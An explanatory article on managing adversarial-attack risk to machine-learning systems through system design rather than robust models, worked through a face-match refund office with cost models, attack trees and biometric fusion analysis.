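# Securing machine-learning systems by changing where predictions are made

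## What it means to move a prediction

A machine-learning model is a program that developers fit to examples instead of writing rule by rule. Many models give wrong answers when someone deliberately alters the input, and researchers have spent more than a decade trying to build models without this weakness. Another approach leaves the model alone and changes the system around it: who may submit an input, which machine runs the model, what equipment records the input, and what happens after the answer. These changes move the point of inference, which is the machine, processing stage and moment at which a model makes a prediction that something else depends on. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, which Raff, Benaroch and Farris posted in 2023 and published at AIES, a conference on AI and ethics, in 2025, makes the fullest case for this approach.

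### An office that pays on a face match

Suppose a public office lets people claim refunds from home. A claimant opens the office's app, photographs her face, and gets her money if the face matches the photograph on file. In a real case, according to Raff and colleagues, fraudsters used stolen photographs and deepfakes to take 77 million dollars from a Chinese government system that checked faces before paying invoices.

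Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016), in *SoK*, describe systems like this as a pipeline that collects an input, processes it digitally, runs the model and acts on the output. In the office, the way from camera to payment looks like this:

1. The phone's camera records a face. A fraudster can hold up a printed photograph or wear a mask, which is called a presentation attack.
2. The app crops and compresses the picture and sends it off. A fraudster who controls the phone can feed in a prepared image in place of what the camera sees. This is camera injection.
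3. The model, on the office's server, compares the picture with the one on file and produces a similarity score. A fraudster can submit a picture with alterations that push the score up, or get an insider to replace the photograph on file.
4. Software compares the score with a threshold and records a match or a failure. If the phone does this step, a fraudster can skip the face altogether and just send the word "match".
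5. The payment system transfers the money. A fraudster who can change the account number at this point doesn't mind if the match was perfectly genuine.

A system's attack surface is all the places where an attacker can feed it input, observe it or alter it. Much of the office's surface has nothing to do with machine learning. More generally, Herpig points out in *Attack surface of machine learning* that conventional routes such as insider threats and denial of service still work, and that machine learning adds new ones.

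The most important new route here is the evasion attack, a change to an input that makes a trained model's prediction wrong. In the usual notation, $f$ is the model, $x$ the original input and $y$ the correct answer, and the attacker looks for an $x'$ with $\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$ and $f(x') \ne y$. The first condition limits the largest change to any single pixel value when $p=\infty$, and the square root of the summed squares of all the changes when $p=2$. The office's fraudster needs a specific error, a match with one particular stranger, which is harder to cause than just any error.

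A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. In the office's threat model, the fraudster might want a payment in a stranger's name, have a dozen photographs of her from social media, own a phone with the app on it, and get five tries before the account locks.

Threat models most often go wrong in describing what the attacker can do. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, sort attackers by the inputs open to them. The most restricted attacker receives a picture and must change it so slightly that no person could tell. Others must preserve some content (a pirated boxing match must stay watchable), or only have to avoid looking suspicious to people nearby. The least restricted can submit anything. The office's fraudster belongs in this last group because nobody watches the claimant at home. If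 a clerk stood next to the camera, the same fraudster would have to pass for an ordinary visitor.

A white-box attacker knows the model fully, a grey-box attacker knows it partly, and a black-box attacker knows it only through its answers. (Papernot and colleagues use "white-box" more broadly, for any attack where the attacker has *some* inside information.) A black-box attacker can still use a transfer attack, which means building or downloading a substitute model, using it to prepare an altered picture, and then giving that picture to the real model. This works because different models often make the same errors. It works less well when the attacker has to guess a lot. Raff and colleagues cite experiments in which at most 33% of attacks succeeded when attackers had imperfect knowledge of the target, compared with 100% for white-box attackers.

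### Another machine, another stage, another moment

Moving the prediction to another machine mostly changes what the attacker knows. If the matching model runs inside the app, every fraudster has a copy, and Papernot and colleagues warned in 2016 that reverse engineering models on smartphones could give attackers white-box access. If the model runs on the server, the fraudster can only send pictures and read the answers. The fraudster still controls the camera, however, so moving the model doesn't protect against a printed photograph or an injected video.

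Moving a prediction to another processing stage changes which alterations survive. The office could run the model on the picture as it arrives, or only after its own software has cropped, resized and recompressed it. In the second case, an alteration has to survive that processing, and some do. Papernot and colleagues describe one experiment in which altered images still fooled an object recogniser after the experimenters had printed and rephotographed them, and another in which printed spectacle frames made a face-recognition model misidentify the wearer.

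The third possibility is to move the prediction in time, usually to after some other check. The office might match faces only for claimants who have already logged in with a key it issued. Timing also matters because an attack takes a while to build, as Raff and colleagues point out, and even quarterly retraining can spoil one built against the previous version of the model.

### What the office could change

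The office could install a gate, a requirement that the claimant must meet before the model will make a prediction. For example, it could hand out a cryptographic key in person and ignore any photograph that arrives without one. Raff and colleagues add that getting past the gate must be riskier or more work than fooling the model, so a gate that accepts any free email address changes very little.

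The office could add a second check, based on different evidence, that the claimant must also pass before receiving any money. For example, it could ask for a fingerprint after the face match. The evidence has to be different because a second face model would receive the same injected video as the first.

Supervised capture means the office records the face with equipment or staff it controls, for instance at a counter. Injection then requires breaking into the office's own camera, and a mask has to fool the clerk too. Gilmer and colleagues expect a serious attacker to use a prosthetic disguise good enough to fool both person and machine, which takes much more effort to make than a pair of printed spectacles.

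Moving the model from the phone to the server denies the fraudster direct access to its parameters. The move protects the model better if the server returns only "match" or "no match", without the score.

Finally, the office can limit what the output can trigger. Since it assumes some false matches will get through, it can cap the first payment, pay only into accounts it has known for three months, or hold the money for a few days while it writes to the claimant's old address.

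Raff and colleagues acknowledge that these changes create more friction for users and more work for engineers. The system also needs a fallback, another route to the same outcome when a check fails or is unavailable. Some people's fingerprints don't scan and some people lose their keys, but the office still owes them money. If its helpdesk pays anyone who knows the claimant's date of birth, a fraudster can avoid the check by ringing the helpdesk.

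### Why not just use a robust model?

A robust model keeps its accuracy on inputs that an attacker has altered. Developers usually get one by adversarial training. At each step they first attack the model themselves, searching for the small change to each training picture that hurts it most, and then adjust the model to get the altered pictures right:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

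Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, $\delta$ for the change and $L$ for the penalty on a wrong answer. Finding the inner maximum takes the most computation. It commonly requires ten rounds of attack per training step, so each step takes about nine times as much computation as a normal one, according to Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Robust models also need more data and more parameters. The best model in that study was trained on 300 million synthetic images, with over $10^{21}$ operations, to classify CIFAR-10, a benchmark of thumbnail images in ten classes. Raff and colleagues estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times as much computation overall as normal training.

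More computation would improve accuracy on attacked images only slowly. Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated from their training runs and estimated that matching human performance on attacked CIFAR-10 images would take about $10^{30}$ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 top-end chips of the time. They also predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%. Human accuracy levels off at about the same point, because some attacks change a picture so much that its original label no longer fits.

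*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench, the field's standard leaderboard, with ordinary models. RobustBench scores every model against the same four attacks. The table shows the most robust model on each of three benchmarks. CIFAR-100 contains thumbnails in 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Benchmark (largest change to any pixel value) | Best ordinary model, unaltered images | Most robust model, unaltered images | Most robust model, under attack |
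|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (8/255) | 99.50% | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (8/255) | 96.08% | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (4/255) | 91.00% | 78.80% | 62.12% |

Comparing robust models with the best ordinary models exaggerates the accuracy lost to robustness, because the best ordinary models often have a different architecture. Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary models of the same architecture and found average losses of 4 to 14 percentage points, depending on the benchmark and the kind of attack. Progress on the leaderboard has stalled. Its newest entry dates from 2024, and *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026), a study from November, still measured RobustBench classifiers from 2020 to 2024.

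These scores hold for one kind of change. An allowance of 8/255 lets the attacker change each pixel by up to eight steps on a 255-step brightness scale, and a model that resists this may do much worse if the attacker spreads the change differently. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a worst-case gap that averages 23.5 points across ten CIFAR-10 models when the tester varies how the change is measured.

None of these tests involved face matching, so the office can't assume the same numbers. The trade-off probably still applies, though. Lower accuracy would affect honest claimants every day, while the protection would help only when somebody mounts the right kind of attack. Gilmer and colleagues go further and argue that lower accuracy on ordinary inputs is itself a security problem, because an attacker can submit unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong, and a model with more errors makes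 that easier. Ian Goodfellow, a co-author, disagrees in the same paper. He thinks it matters more whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and common to many models, and that the right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. In one comparison that the paper reproduces, a particular robust model was worth using only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time. Goodfellow's view seems more useful to the office, because somebody could estimate how often attackers are present. Raff and colleagues build their cost model around the same frequency.

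Certified robustness offers something stronger than a test score. For a given input, a certification method calculates a distance within which no change can alter the model's answer, whatever attack produced it. The most flexible method is randomized smoothing, which runs the model on many copies of the picture, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the guaranteed distance as

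$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ a lower bound on how often the top answer comes up, $p_B$ an upper bound for the runner-up, and $\Phi^{-1}$ the inverse of the normal distribution function. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and a split of 90% to 10%, $r$ comes to about 0.64.

According to *LipNeXt* (2026), smoothing takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the model to predict the label of each image, and the guarantee still has a small chance of being wrong, typically below 0.1%. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) cuts the computing by nearly a factor of ten. Guarantees at larger distances remain hard to get. In that paper's comparison on CIFAR-10, an older method based on uniform noise certifies 69.8% of images at a distance of 0.5 and only 29.2% at 3.0. Other methods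 trace ranges of values through every layer of the network and need no sampling, but they use a lot of memory and restrict the choice of model.

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a valid certificate doesn't make a system secure. It gives the distance to the nearest input that would change the answer, but doesn't show whether the current answer is right. If a fraudster's altered picture already scores as a match, the office may be able to certify that match, and the certificate then guarantees that small further changes won't undo the fraud. Similarly, a model that gives the same answer to everything would be certified on every input, including those it gets wrong.

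The guarantee also covers only one way of measuring change. For a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a certificate of distance 1 under the sum-of-squares measure does not cover an attacker who shifts every pixel value by more than 1/388, which is less than one brightness step. The guarantee usually doesn't cover rotations at all. A fraudster who can read the certificates also learns where not to search. Cullen and colleagues fear "security theater", in which owners who hear the word "guaranteed" neglect their other defences. They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and reply that complacency will probably cancel the gain. That forecast about people is weaker than the mathematics behind the guarantee. An office that understood its certificates could still use them as one signal among several.

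### Where the idea comes from

Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot observe in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that machine learning developed on the assumption that nobody is tampering with the data. People who filtered spam or detected malware could not assume this, and their early work on the security of learning systems started from opponents they could observe. Papernot and colleagues then extended the threat model to the whole data pipeline. Most research on altered images started instead from a set of rules in which the attacker receives a random picture and may change it only slightly. In 2018 Gilmer and colleagues counted well over fifty defence papers that followed these rules, but they couldn't find a real product whose attackers had to obey them. The favourite example was a stop sign with subtle markings that fool a self-driving car, but an attacker could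 simply knock the sign over, and the car has to cope with missing signs anyway. The defences were unreliable even under these rules. Adaptive attackers, who know a defence and design the attack against it, had shown 18 of them to be weaker than first reported, and defences for language models have since had the same problem.

Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to study more realistic attackers. Raff and colleagues tell the people who run the systems that they can often change what a realistic attacker is able to do. They reviewed eight published cases of supposedly real-world attacks and judged that six needed either a design change or no remedy at all. This is expert opinion after the fact, since nobody rebuilt those systems and attacked them again. They wanted robust methods as part of the answer in the other two cases, an antivirus product that any customer could take apart and a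 face-recognition service whose training data and code anyone could download because a web service was badly configured. They also say that governments, banks and companies that supply models to others should plan for robust models, because attackers with enough time and money will eventually target the model itself.

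## When a design change beats a robust model, in theory

Raff and colleagues support their advice with a cost model. It compares the average cost of one prediction by an ordinary model with the average cost of the same prediction by a robust one, using five quantities:

- $A$ is the ordinary model's accuracy.
- $p$ is the share of all predictions that are attacks.
- $z$ is the accuracy that developers give up to get robustness, so the robust model's accuracy is $A-z$.
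- $c_n$ is the cost of an ordinary error.
- $c_a$ is the cost of an error that an attacker causes.

### The break-even point

Take the refund office again. A share $1-p$ of its claims is honest, and the ordinary model gets $1-A$ of those wrong. The rest are attacks, and Raff and colleagues assume that every one of them succeeds. The robust model makes more ordinary errors, $1-A+z$. Raff and colleagues say that no attack on it succeeds, but their equation is a little less generous, because it gives the robust model the same error rate on attacked inputs as on honest ones. The two models cost the same when

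$$c_n(1-p)(1-A) + c_a p = c_n(1-p)(1-A+z) + c_a p(1-A+z)$$

Subtracting $c_n(1-p)(1-A)$ from both sides and collecting the attack terms on the left gives

$$c_a p(A-z) = c_n(1-p)z$$

The left side is what the robust model saves on attacks, and the right side is what it costs in extra mistakes about honest people. Solving for $z$ gives the largest accuracy loss worth accepting:

$$z^* = \frac{p\,c_a A}{c_n(1-p)+c_a p}$$

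Two misprints make this harder to follow in the paper. The simplified equation is missing a $z$ in the $c_n$ term, and the later equation that adds training costs has a minus sign instead of a plus. Raff and colleagues' break-even results are still correct.

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of claims are attacks. If both kinds of error cost the same, the formula simplifies to $z^* = pA$, or 0.95 percentage points, so a robust model is worth using only if it is at least 94.05% accurate. Few robust models lose so little accuracy. Bunzel found average losses of 4 to 14 points, and at equal costs, attacks would have to make up roughly 4% to 15% of all predictions to justify them. This is why Raff and colleagues advise most companies not to build robust models.

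They also admit that equal costs are unrealistic. A borrower whose loan was approved by mistake may repay it or be forced to by a court, but a fraudster will have moved the money to an uncooperative country. If an adversarial error costs 100 times as much as an ordinary one, $z^*$ rises to about 48 points. The robust model could then get more than half of the honest claims wrong and still be cheaper.

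If a gate in front of the ordinary model stops 99% of attacks, the share $p$ falls from 1% to 0.01%, and $z^*$ drops back to about 0.94 points. The hundredfold cut in attacks cancels the hundredfold difference in cost, without any change to the model.

Raff and colleagues also write that a robust model helps most when the ordinary model is least accurate. Their formula gives the opposite result, since $z^*$ rises with $A$. An inaccurate model would get many of the attacked inputs wrong even without the attack, so robustness prevents fewer errors.

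### Four designs for one office

Suppose an ordinary error costs the office $5 of staff time and a successful fraud costs $500. The robust model gives up 5 points of accuracy, and the gate, for now, costs nothing to run. With the same $A$ and $p$ as before, these invented figures lead to the following average costs per claim:

| Design | Ordinary errors | Fraud | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model, no gate | $0.25 | $5.00 | $5.25 |
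| Robust model, no gate | $0.50 | $0.50 | $1.00 |
| Ordinary model behind a gate | $0.25 | $0.05 | $0.30 |
| Robust model behind a gate | $0.50 | under $0.01 | $0.50 |

Raff and colleagues add the extra cost of training the robust model as a premium, $D_R$, which must be per prediction because the other terms are. With equal error costs, the robust model pays for itself only if $c_n > D_R/(Ap-z)$. If $z$ is larger than $Ap$, it never does.

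Suppose robust training costs the office an extra $100,000. Without a gate, the robust model saves about $4.25 per claim, so the office recovers the extra cost after about 23,500 claims. With the gate, the robust model costs 20 cents more per claim than the ordinary model, so the office never recovers it. An office that retrains every quarter pays the extra cost every quarter.

### Keeping attacks away from the model

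Raff and colleagues propose three ways to lower $p$ that each restrict when a prediction is available or how long it stays useful. One is the gate, which sets a minimum effort for any attack on the model behind it. They suggest using a cryptographic key or a credit card sign-up as the gate.

Another design change is to add hand-written rules. For example, the office might refuse to run a face match for anyone whose bank details changed that week. Raff and colleagues argue that people who write a rule can think through how someone would get round it, which is much harder to do for a trained model. That advantage may be shrinking. Schneier (2026), in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?*, describes AI models finding and exploiting large numbers of software vulnerabilities, and expects the same to happen soon to other systems of rules.

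Third, besides retraining the model every quarter, the office could make each match expire after ten minutes, so that a fraudster can't collect one today and use it next month.

Limiting what a match can trigger lowers $c_a$ instead. Wagner says similarly in lecture notes on security principles that giving programs as few privileges as possible reduces the expected cost of failure, though not its likelihood. If the office caps a first payment so that a fraud costs $50 instead of $500, $z^*$ falls from 48 points to about 9, even with no gate.

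### Estimating the share of attacks

All these calculations need a value for $p$, which is unknown at first. Raff and colleagues recommend random audits, in which people re-examine a random sample of predictions carefully enough to establish the right answer. The results give a statistical upper bound on $p$. They give no sample sizes, but the calculation is standard. If a share $p$ of predictions are attacks, the chance that $n$ random audits find none is $(1-p)^n$. That chance is about 5% for $p = 0.1\%$ and $n = 3{,}000$, so after 3,000 audits that find no attacks, the office can say with 95% confidence that $p$ is below about 0.1%.

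The auditors have to recognise attacks, because a deepfake that fools them goes into the records as an honest claim. If they catch only half of the attacks they see, the ceiling doubles to 0.2%. Audits also cover only a past period, so they won't include a gang that discovers the office next week.

Even a valid ceiling may be too high to rule out a robust model. At $p = 0.1\%$, if adversarial errors cost 100 times as much as ordinary ones, $z^*$ is 8.6 points, which would justify quite a few robust models. If they cost 1,000 times as much, $z^*$ is over 47 points. To get it below one point, the office would need about 28,000 clean audits in the first case and 280,000 in the second. Auditing therefore works well when attacks are frequent and do little damage, but badly when they are rare and ruinous.

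An average also doesn't distinguish small weekly losses from a single loss that closes the office. In *Cyber risk quantification for adversarial machine learning attacks*, Malik, Muthalagu and colleagues (2026) simulate many possible outcomes from ranges of likelihood and impact to produce a distribution of losses instead of one expected value. That suits rare attacks better, although somebody still has to supply the ranges.

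Raff and colleagues suggest looking at customers as well as single predictions. Their example is a translation service with a user who appears to live in France but queries many language pairs, none of which include French. Each query is harmless, but together they could be an attempt to copy the model.

### Which attacks are worth worrying about

Evasion is only one kind of attack. In a poisoning attack, someone tampers with the training data. In an inversion attack, someone extracts private training data or a copy of the model. Raff and colleagues apply their cost model to all three kinds at three levels of attacker knowledge:

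| Attack | Black-box | Grey-box | White-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Unrealistic ($p \approx 0$) | Unrealistic ($p \approx 0$) | Impractical ($p \approx 0$) |
| Inversion and model stealing | Solvable (low $p$) | Solvable (low $p$) | Impractical ($p \approx 0$) |
| Evasion | Realistic (low $p$) | Realistic (medium $p$) | Impractical ($p \approx 0$) |

"Unrealistic" means that the attack is unlikely unless the defender has been negligent. "Impractical" means that the attacker would need so much information that the attack isn't worth the effort. "Solvable" means that other tools deal with it. For inversion, the main tool is differential privacy, which adds calibrated randomness so that an observer can learn little about any one person in the data. For poisoning, developers can cryptographically sign each training example and its label to detect later tampering, and restore an earlier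 copy of the data if they find any. Only attacks in the "realistic" cells require a robust model, and a gate is supposed to leave no attacks in those cells.

The white-box verdicts depend on the argument that attackers have easier alternatives. Someone with enough access to a hospital's systems to alter a scan unnoticed could just change the diagnosis in the patient's record. This argument is convincing for a hospital but much less so for a company that ships its model to customers, as Raff and colleagues accept in their review of eight published cases.

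They say that the entries come from the scenario and "our judgment", and that the grid describes an average company. Some entries rest on judgement where a calculation is needed. In the poisoning row, they combine $p \approx 0$ with a large $c_a$ and conclude that the risk is about zero, but the product of a tiny number and a large one can be any size. If one prediction in a million is an attack, and each attack costs a million times as much as an ordinary error, attacks cost the company 20 times as much as all the ordinary errors of a 95% accurate model.

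Other experts have reached a similar ranking. Bitton, Maman and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Cybersecurity Risk of Real World, Machine Learning Production Systems*, asked eight specialists to compare the features of attacks in pairs and combined the answers into severity scores. Black-box evasion ranked among the most severe attacks because it requires so little of the attacker, while poisoning scored low because the attacker needs write access to the training data. Model stealing also ranked near the top, although Raff and colleagues count it as solvable. The scores are based on opinion rather than a count of attacks, though the specialists agreed fairly strongly (0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1).

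### What an attack costs the attacker

The cost model takes $p$ as given. The attacker's budget helps explain why a gate would lower $p$, and when it wouldn't. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top of a diagram and the ways of reaching it underneath. The attacker pays the total cost of all required steps and picks the cheapest option where there are alternatives.

In Schneier's example, the cheapest way into a safe without special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. If the owner pays that person more, the bribe rises to $80,000. But the cost of opening the safe rises only to $60,000, because an attacker can hire thugs for that amount instead.

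Suppose that fooling the office's face match costs a fraudster $300, and stealing a claimant's key costs $2,000. A gate that also requires the key raises the cost of fraud to $2,300, but it needs a helpdesk for people who lose their keys. If a fraudster can talk the helpdesk into a payment for $50, the gate has made fraud cheaper than before. If the helpdesk is strict and fooling it costs $600, the cheapest attack costs $600, even if a robust model raises the cost of fooling the face match to $3,000.

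The cost model leaves out fraudsters who switch to the helpdesk. They never reach the face model, so $p$ no longer counts them, but the office still loses the money. A falling $p$ is therefore good evidence that the gate is protecting the model, but weaker evidence that it is protecting the office.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World*, recommend designing systems around this kind of budget, so that a small effort by the defender forces a disproportionately large one on the attacker. They call this work-factor analysis. Their advice draws on attacks they developed against deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. An attack seldom worked the first time, even when the attacker knew all the software and every parameter of the model. They therefore suggest that a system stop accepting inputs and revealing answers after several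 wrong ones.

A lockout like this takes little effort to add and can greatly reduce a fraudster's chance of success. If each try has a 10% chance of success, independently of the others, a fraudster with unlimited tries will get through eventually, while one with five tries has a 41% chance. But someone with a hundred stolen identities gets five hundred tries unless the office also counts tries by device or bank account.

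Evtimov and colleagues similarly argue for controlling how the system captures its input. An attacker who has to put something in front of a real camera, rather than inject an image, needs expensive equipment or detailed knowledge of the model. Video makes the attack harder still, because the model's predictions under a physical attack tend to change from frame to frame, and the defender can treat those changes as a sign of an attack.

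Evtimov and colleagues also warn that many of the weaknesses they found were in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, so improving each model would not have fixed them. This risk applies to any second check. They report all this as experience and publish no success rates or costs, so it's good evidence that these things happen, but not of how often.

Attack graphs combine the probabilities of attack steps, much as Schneier's trees combine their costs. Bitton and colleagues extended MulVAL, a program that finds every route through a network to an attacker's goal, to cover attacks on machine learning. Their method multiplies the likelihoods of steps that must all succeed, and calculates the chance that at least one works when there are alternatives. It then multiplies a route's likelihood by its impact to get a risk score.

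In the worked example, an attacker can query a prediction service directly to look for an evasion attack. This route has a likelihood of 0.6 and an impact of 0.33, for a risk of 0.2. Another route reaches the training data through a vulnerable web server and a vulnerable database. Its three steps have likelihoods of 0.71, 0.61 and 0.35, which multiply to about 0.15. Its impact is twice that of the direct route, but its risk is only 0.1, so the defender should block the direct route first. The likelihoods come from a scoring table for low, medium and high grades, not from observed attacks. Multiplying them also assumes that success at one step doesn't affect the likelihood of success at the next, which is a serious assumption for steps such as a face check followed by a fingerprint check.

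### Attackers respond to the defence

Some attackers will do the sums themselves. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, model defence as a game in which both sides act only when it pays. An attacker spends $O$ on each attempt, gains $R_+$ if it succeeds and loses $R_-$ if it fails. Attacking is worthwhile if the success rate is above

$$\mu = \frac{O + R_-}{R_+ + R_-}$$

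Suppose an attempt on the office costs $20, a success brings $400 and failure has no consequences. Then $\mu$ is 5%, so fraud breaks even when 19 attempts in 20 fail. Samsinger and colleagues think that $\mu$ is usually close to zero, since few attackers face any penalty. If the office caps the first payment at $40, $\mu$ rises to 50%. If it keeps the $400 payment but each failed attempt costs the fraudster a further $400 on average, perhaps because the office reports failed attempts to the police and some lead to fines, $\mu$ rises to about 53%.

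An attacker who reasons this way attacks at every opportunity when the success rate is above $\mu$ and not at all when it is below. So $p$ may hardly change as defences improve, then fall suddenly. The 99% gate in the example could turn out to be a 20% gate or a 100% gate, depending on whether the fraudsters' success rate ends up above or below $\mu$.

The cost model leaves out the fact that robust models can also deter attackers. If a robust model makes fraud unprofitable, the fraudsters leave, $p$ falls to nearly zero, and the cheaper, ordinary model becomes the better choice under the formula. The office switches back and the fraudsters return. In the mathematical equilibrium, both sides choose at random between their options, but Samsinger and colleagues doubt that this equilibrium matters in practice, because a small change by either side makes the other commit entirely to one option.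 *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016) also concludes that a defender should randomise, and that the attacker should imitate normal behaviour while sticking to the attacks that pay best. Such an attacker would be hard to find in an audit.

The office should therefore put into the formula the value of $p$ it expects *after* a change, not the one it measured before. The same applies to the gate. Removing it because the audits have found no fraud would be a mistake if the gate is why they found none.

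Estimating the future $p$ means guessing what attackers want, and the guess can be wrong. *Adversaries With Incentives* (2024) proposes training models against attackers with particular interests instead of against the worst case. Its main stated limitation is that the more precisely a defender models incentives, the greater the risk of getting them wrong. For example, a payment cap will change the behavior of a fraudster who wants money, but not of someone who wants to embarrass the office.

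### Attacks fail, and so do robust models

Raff and colleagues assume that every attack on an ordinary model succeeds, but they also quote a 33% ceiling on the success rate of attackers with imperfect knowledge. That figure comes from Richards, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Transfer Attacks With Unknown Data and Class Overlap*. Earlier tests of transfer attacks usually let the attacker train a substitute model on the same data as the target. Richards and colleagues varied how many classes and training images the two models shared. The attacker could not query the target and had only one attempt.

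They measured success as the drop in the target's accuracy, so 33% means a loss of 33 percentage points, not one successful attack in three. In one setting the drop was slightly larger, at 35 points. If attacks lower accuracy by $d$ instead of reducing it to zero, $d$ replaces $A$ in the numerator of $z^*$ in the cost model. With $d = 0.35$, 1% attacks and adversarial errors that cost 100 times as much, $z^*$ falls from 48 points to about 18.

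That makes ordinary models look better, but the results were erratic. On CIFAR-100, attacks worked better on average when the two models shared fewer classes. On Mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, they worked slightly better when the models shared more. Results varied most between runs when the models shared few classes, so an attacker with one chance couldn't know what to expect. This uncertainty is a deterrent, but not a permanent one, because Richards and colleagues also built a modified attack whose success is much easier to predict, though it requires a lot of computing.

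Raff and colleagues cite the same study as evidence that retraining can sharply reduce an attack's success, but it doesn't quite show this. Richards and colleagues compared separately built models with different data, and successive versions of one model probably have much more in common.

The other assumption, that attacks don't hurt a robust model, is just as doubtful. Richards and colleagues adversarially trained both models, but it helped less than they had expected. When the two models had few classes in common, the target did up to 5.9 points worse under attack than without it. They suspect adversarial training overfits to the kinds of attack the defender can generate from its own data.

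Samsinger and colleagues avoid the assumption by using measured accuracy under attack. Their rule is not to defend a model if the attackable share of inputs is at most

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{acc}}}{\Delta_{\text{acc}} + \Delta_{\text{rob}}}$$

where $\Delta_{\text{acc}}$ is the accuracy lost on unaltered inputs and $\Delta_{\text{rob}}$ is the accuracy gained on attacked ones. Both kinds of error cost the same. For one well-known CIFAR-10 model, whose accuracy on unaltered images fell from 95.2% to 87.3%, the threshold is about 17%. For another set of defences it is about 10%. Putting the first model's accuracies into the formula of Raff and colleagues gives only 8.3%. The two rules would agree exactly if ordinary models always failed under attack and robust models never suffered from it, so these two assumptions make robustness look about twice as attractive as it was for that model.

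The accuracy loss $z$ isn't always positive, either. *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning* (2025) tested adversarial training on a credit-risk model, scored by how often it ranks a risky account above a safe one. The score on unaltered data rose slightly, from about 0.735 to 0.743, which leaves the cost of training as the only objection. But the score under attack also rose by just 0.008, from 0.658 to 0.666, so the office would be paying for very little added robustness.

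### What the gate costs honest people

The equations leave out the friction that a gate creates, so they understate the gate's cost. In the table of four designs, the ordinary model behind a gate costs 70 cents less per claim than the robust model without one. That advantage disappears if the friction costs honest claimants and staff more than 70 cents per claim.

Replacing lost keys could easily make the gate more expensive than the robust model. If one claimant in fifty loses a key and each replacement takes $50 of staff time, the gate adds about a dollar to the cost of the average claim. The robust model is then cheaper, with its $100,000 training premium spread over a million claims. If only one claimant in five hundred loses a key, the gate is much cheaper. Either cost would be small to a bank that loses $50,000 to each fraud, and it might well pay for both.

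Friction is easier to measure than $p$ because the office can count helpdesk calls about lost keys, although it will have more trouble counting people who give up on their refund without calling.

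## Laboratory experiments on adding a fingerprint check to face recognition

Raff and colleagues suggest fingerprints as a remedy for the Chinese tax-invoice fraud because they consider fingerprints harder to fake than faces. They add that an office could combine several checks. They cite no experiments for either suggestion. In several experiments in biometrics, the identification of people by their bodies or behaviour, an attacker with a single good fake got past a combined system most of the time. The attacker's success depends largely on how the system combines the two results.

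### Both, either, or a sum

Suppose, using invented figures, that the refund office's face match wrongly rejects 2% of honest claimants and that a fraudster defeats it in 60% of attempts. For a fingerprint check, the corresponding rates are 3% and 20%.

If claimants must pass both checks, and passing one doesn't affect the chance of passing the other, an honest claimant passes with probability $0.98 \times 0.97 = 0.9506$, so the office rejects 4.94% of honest claimants. A fraudster passes with probability $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$.

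If passing either check is enough, the office rejects only $0.02 \times 0.03 = 0.06\%$ of honest claimants, but a fraudster succeeds with probability $1 - 0.4 \times 0.8 = 68\%$, which is worse than with the face match alone. Few offices would choose this arrangement on purpose, but an office can create it by accident if it pays people with unreadable fingerprints on a face match alone, because a fraudster can claim to have worn fingertips.

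The table gives the average cost per claim, again assuming that 1% of claims are attacks, an ordinary error costs $5 and a successful fraud costs $500.

| Arrangement | Honest claimants rejected | Attacks that succeed | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face only | 2% | 60% | $3.10 |
| Fingerprint only | 3% | 20% | $1.15 |
| Both must pass, attacks independent | 4.94% | 12% | $0.84 |
| Both must pass, attacks fully dependent | 4.94% | 20% | $1.24 |
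| Either suffices, attacks independent | 0.06% | 68% | $3.40 |

The "fully dependent" row matters because independence is only an assumption. If attacks on the two checks succeed with probabilities $a$ and $b$, the chance of defeating both can be anything from $\max(0,\,a+b-1)$ to $\min(a,b)$, here 0 to 20%. For example, if a fifth of the fraudsters are professionals who always defeat both checks, and the rest defeat the face match half the time but never the fingerprint check, the separate success rates are still 60% and 20%, but the combined rate is 20%. The face match then stops nobody who gets past the fingerprint check, so the office would save money by dropping the face match.

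The third arrangement, called score-level fusion, adds the two similarity scores and compares the total with a single threshold. It can reject fewer honest people, because an excellent face match can make up for a smudged fingerprint. No simple formula gives a fraudster's chance of success, which depends on the weight of each score and on how high fakes score. Most of the experiments tested this arrangement.

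### Which check comes first

When claimants must pass both checks, the order affects who reaches the second check but not who gets paid. If the fingerprint comes first, a fifth of attackers reach the face model, and attacks fall from 1% of its inputs to about 0.2%. In the cost model of Raff and colleagues, with equal error costs and a 95% accurate model, this lowers the largest accuracy loss worth accepting for a robust face model from 0.95 to about 0.2 percentage points. If the face match comes first, attacks make up about 0.6% of the fingerprint check's inputs.

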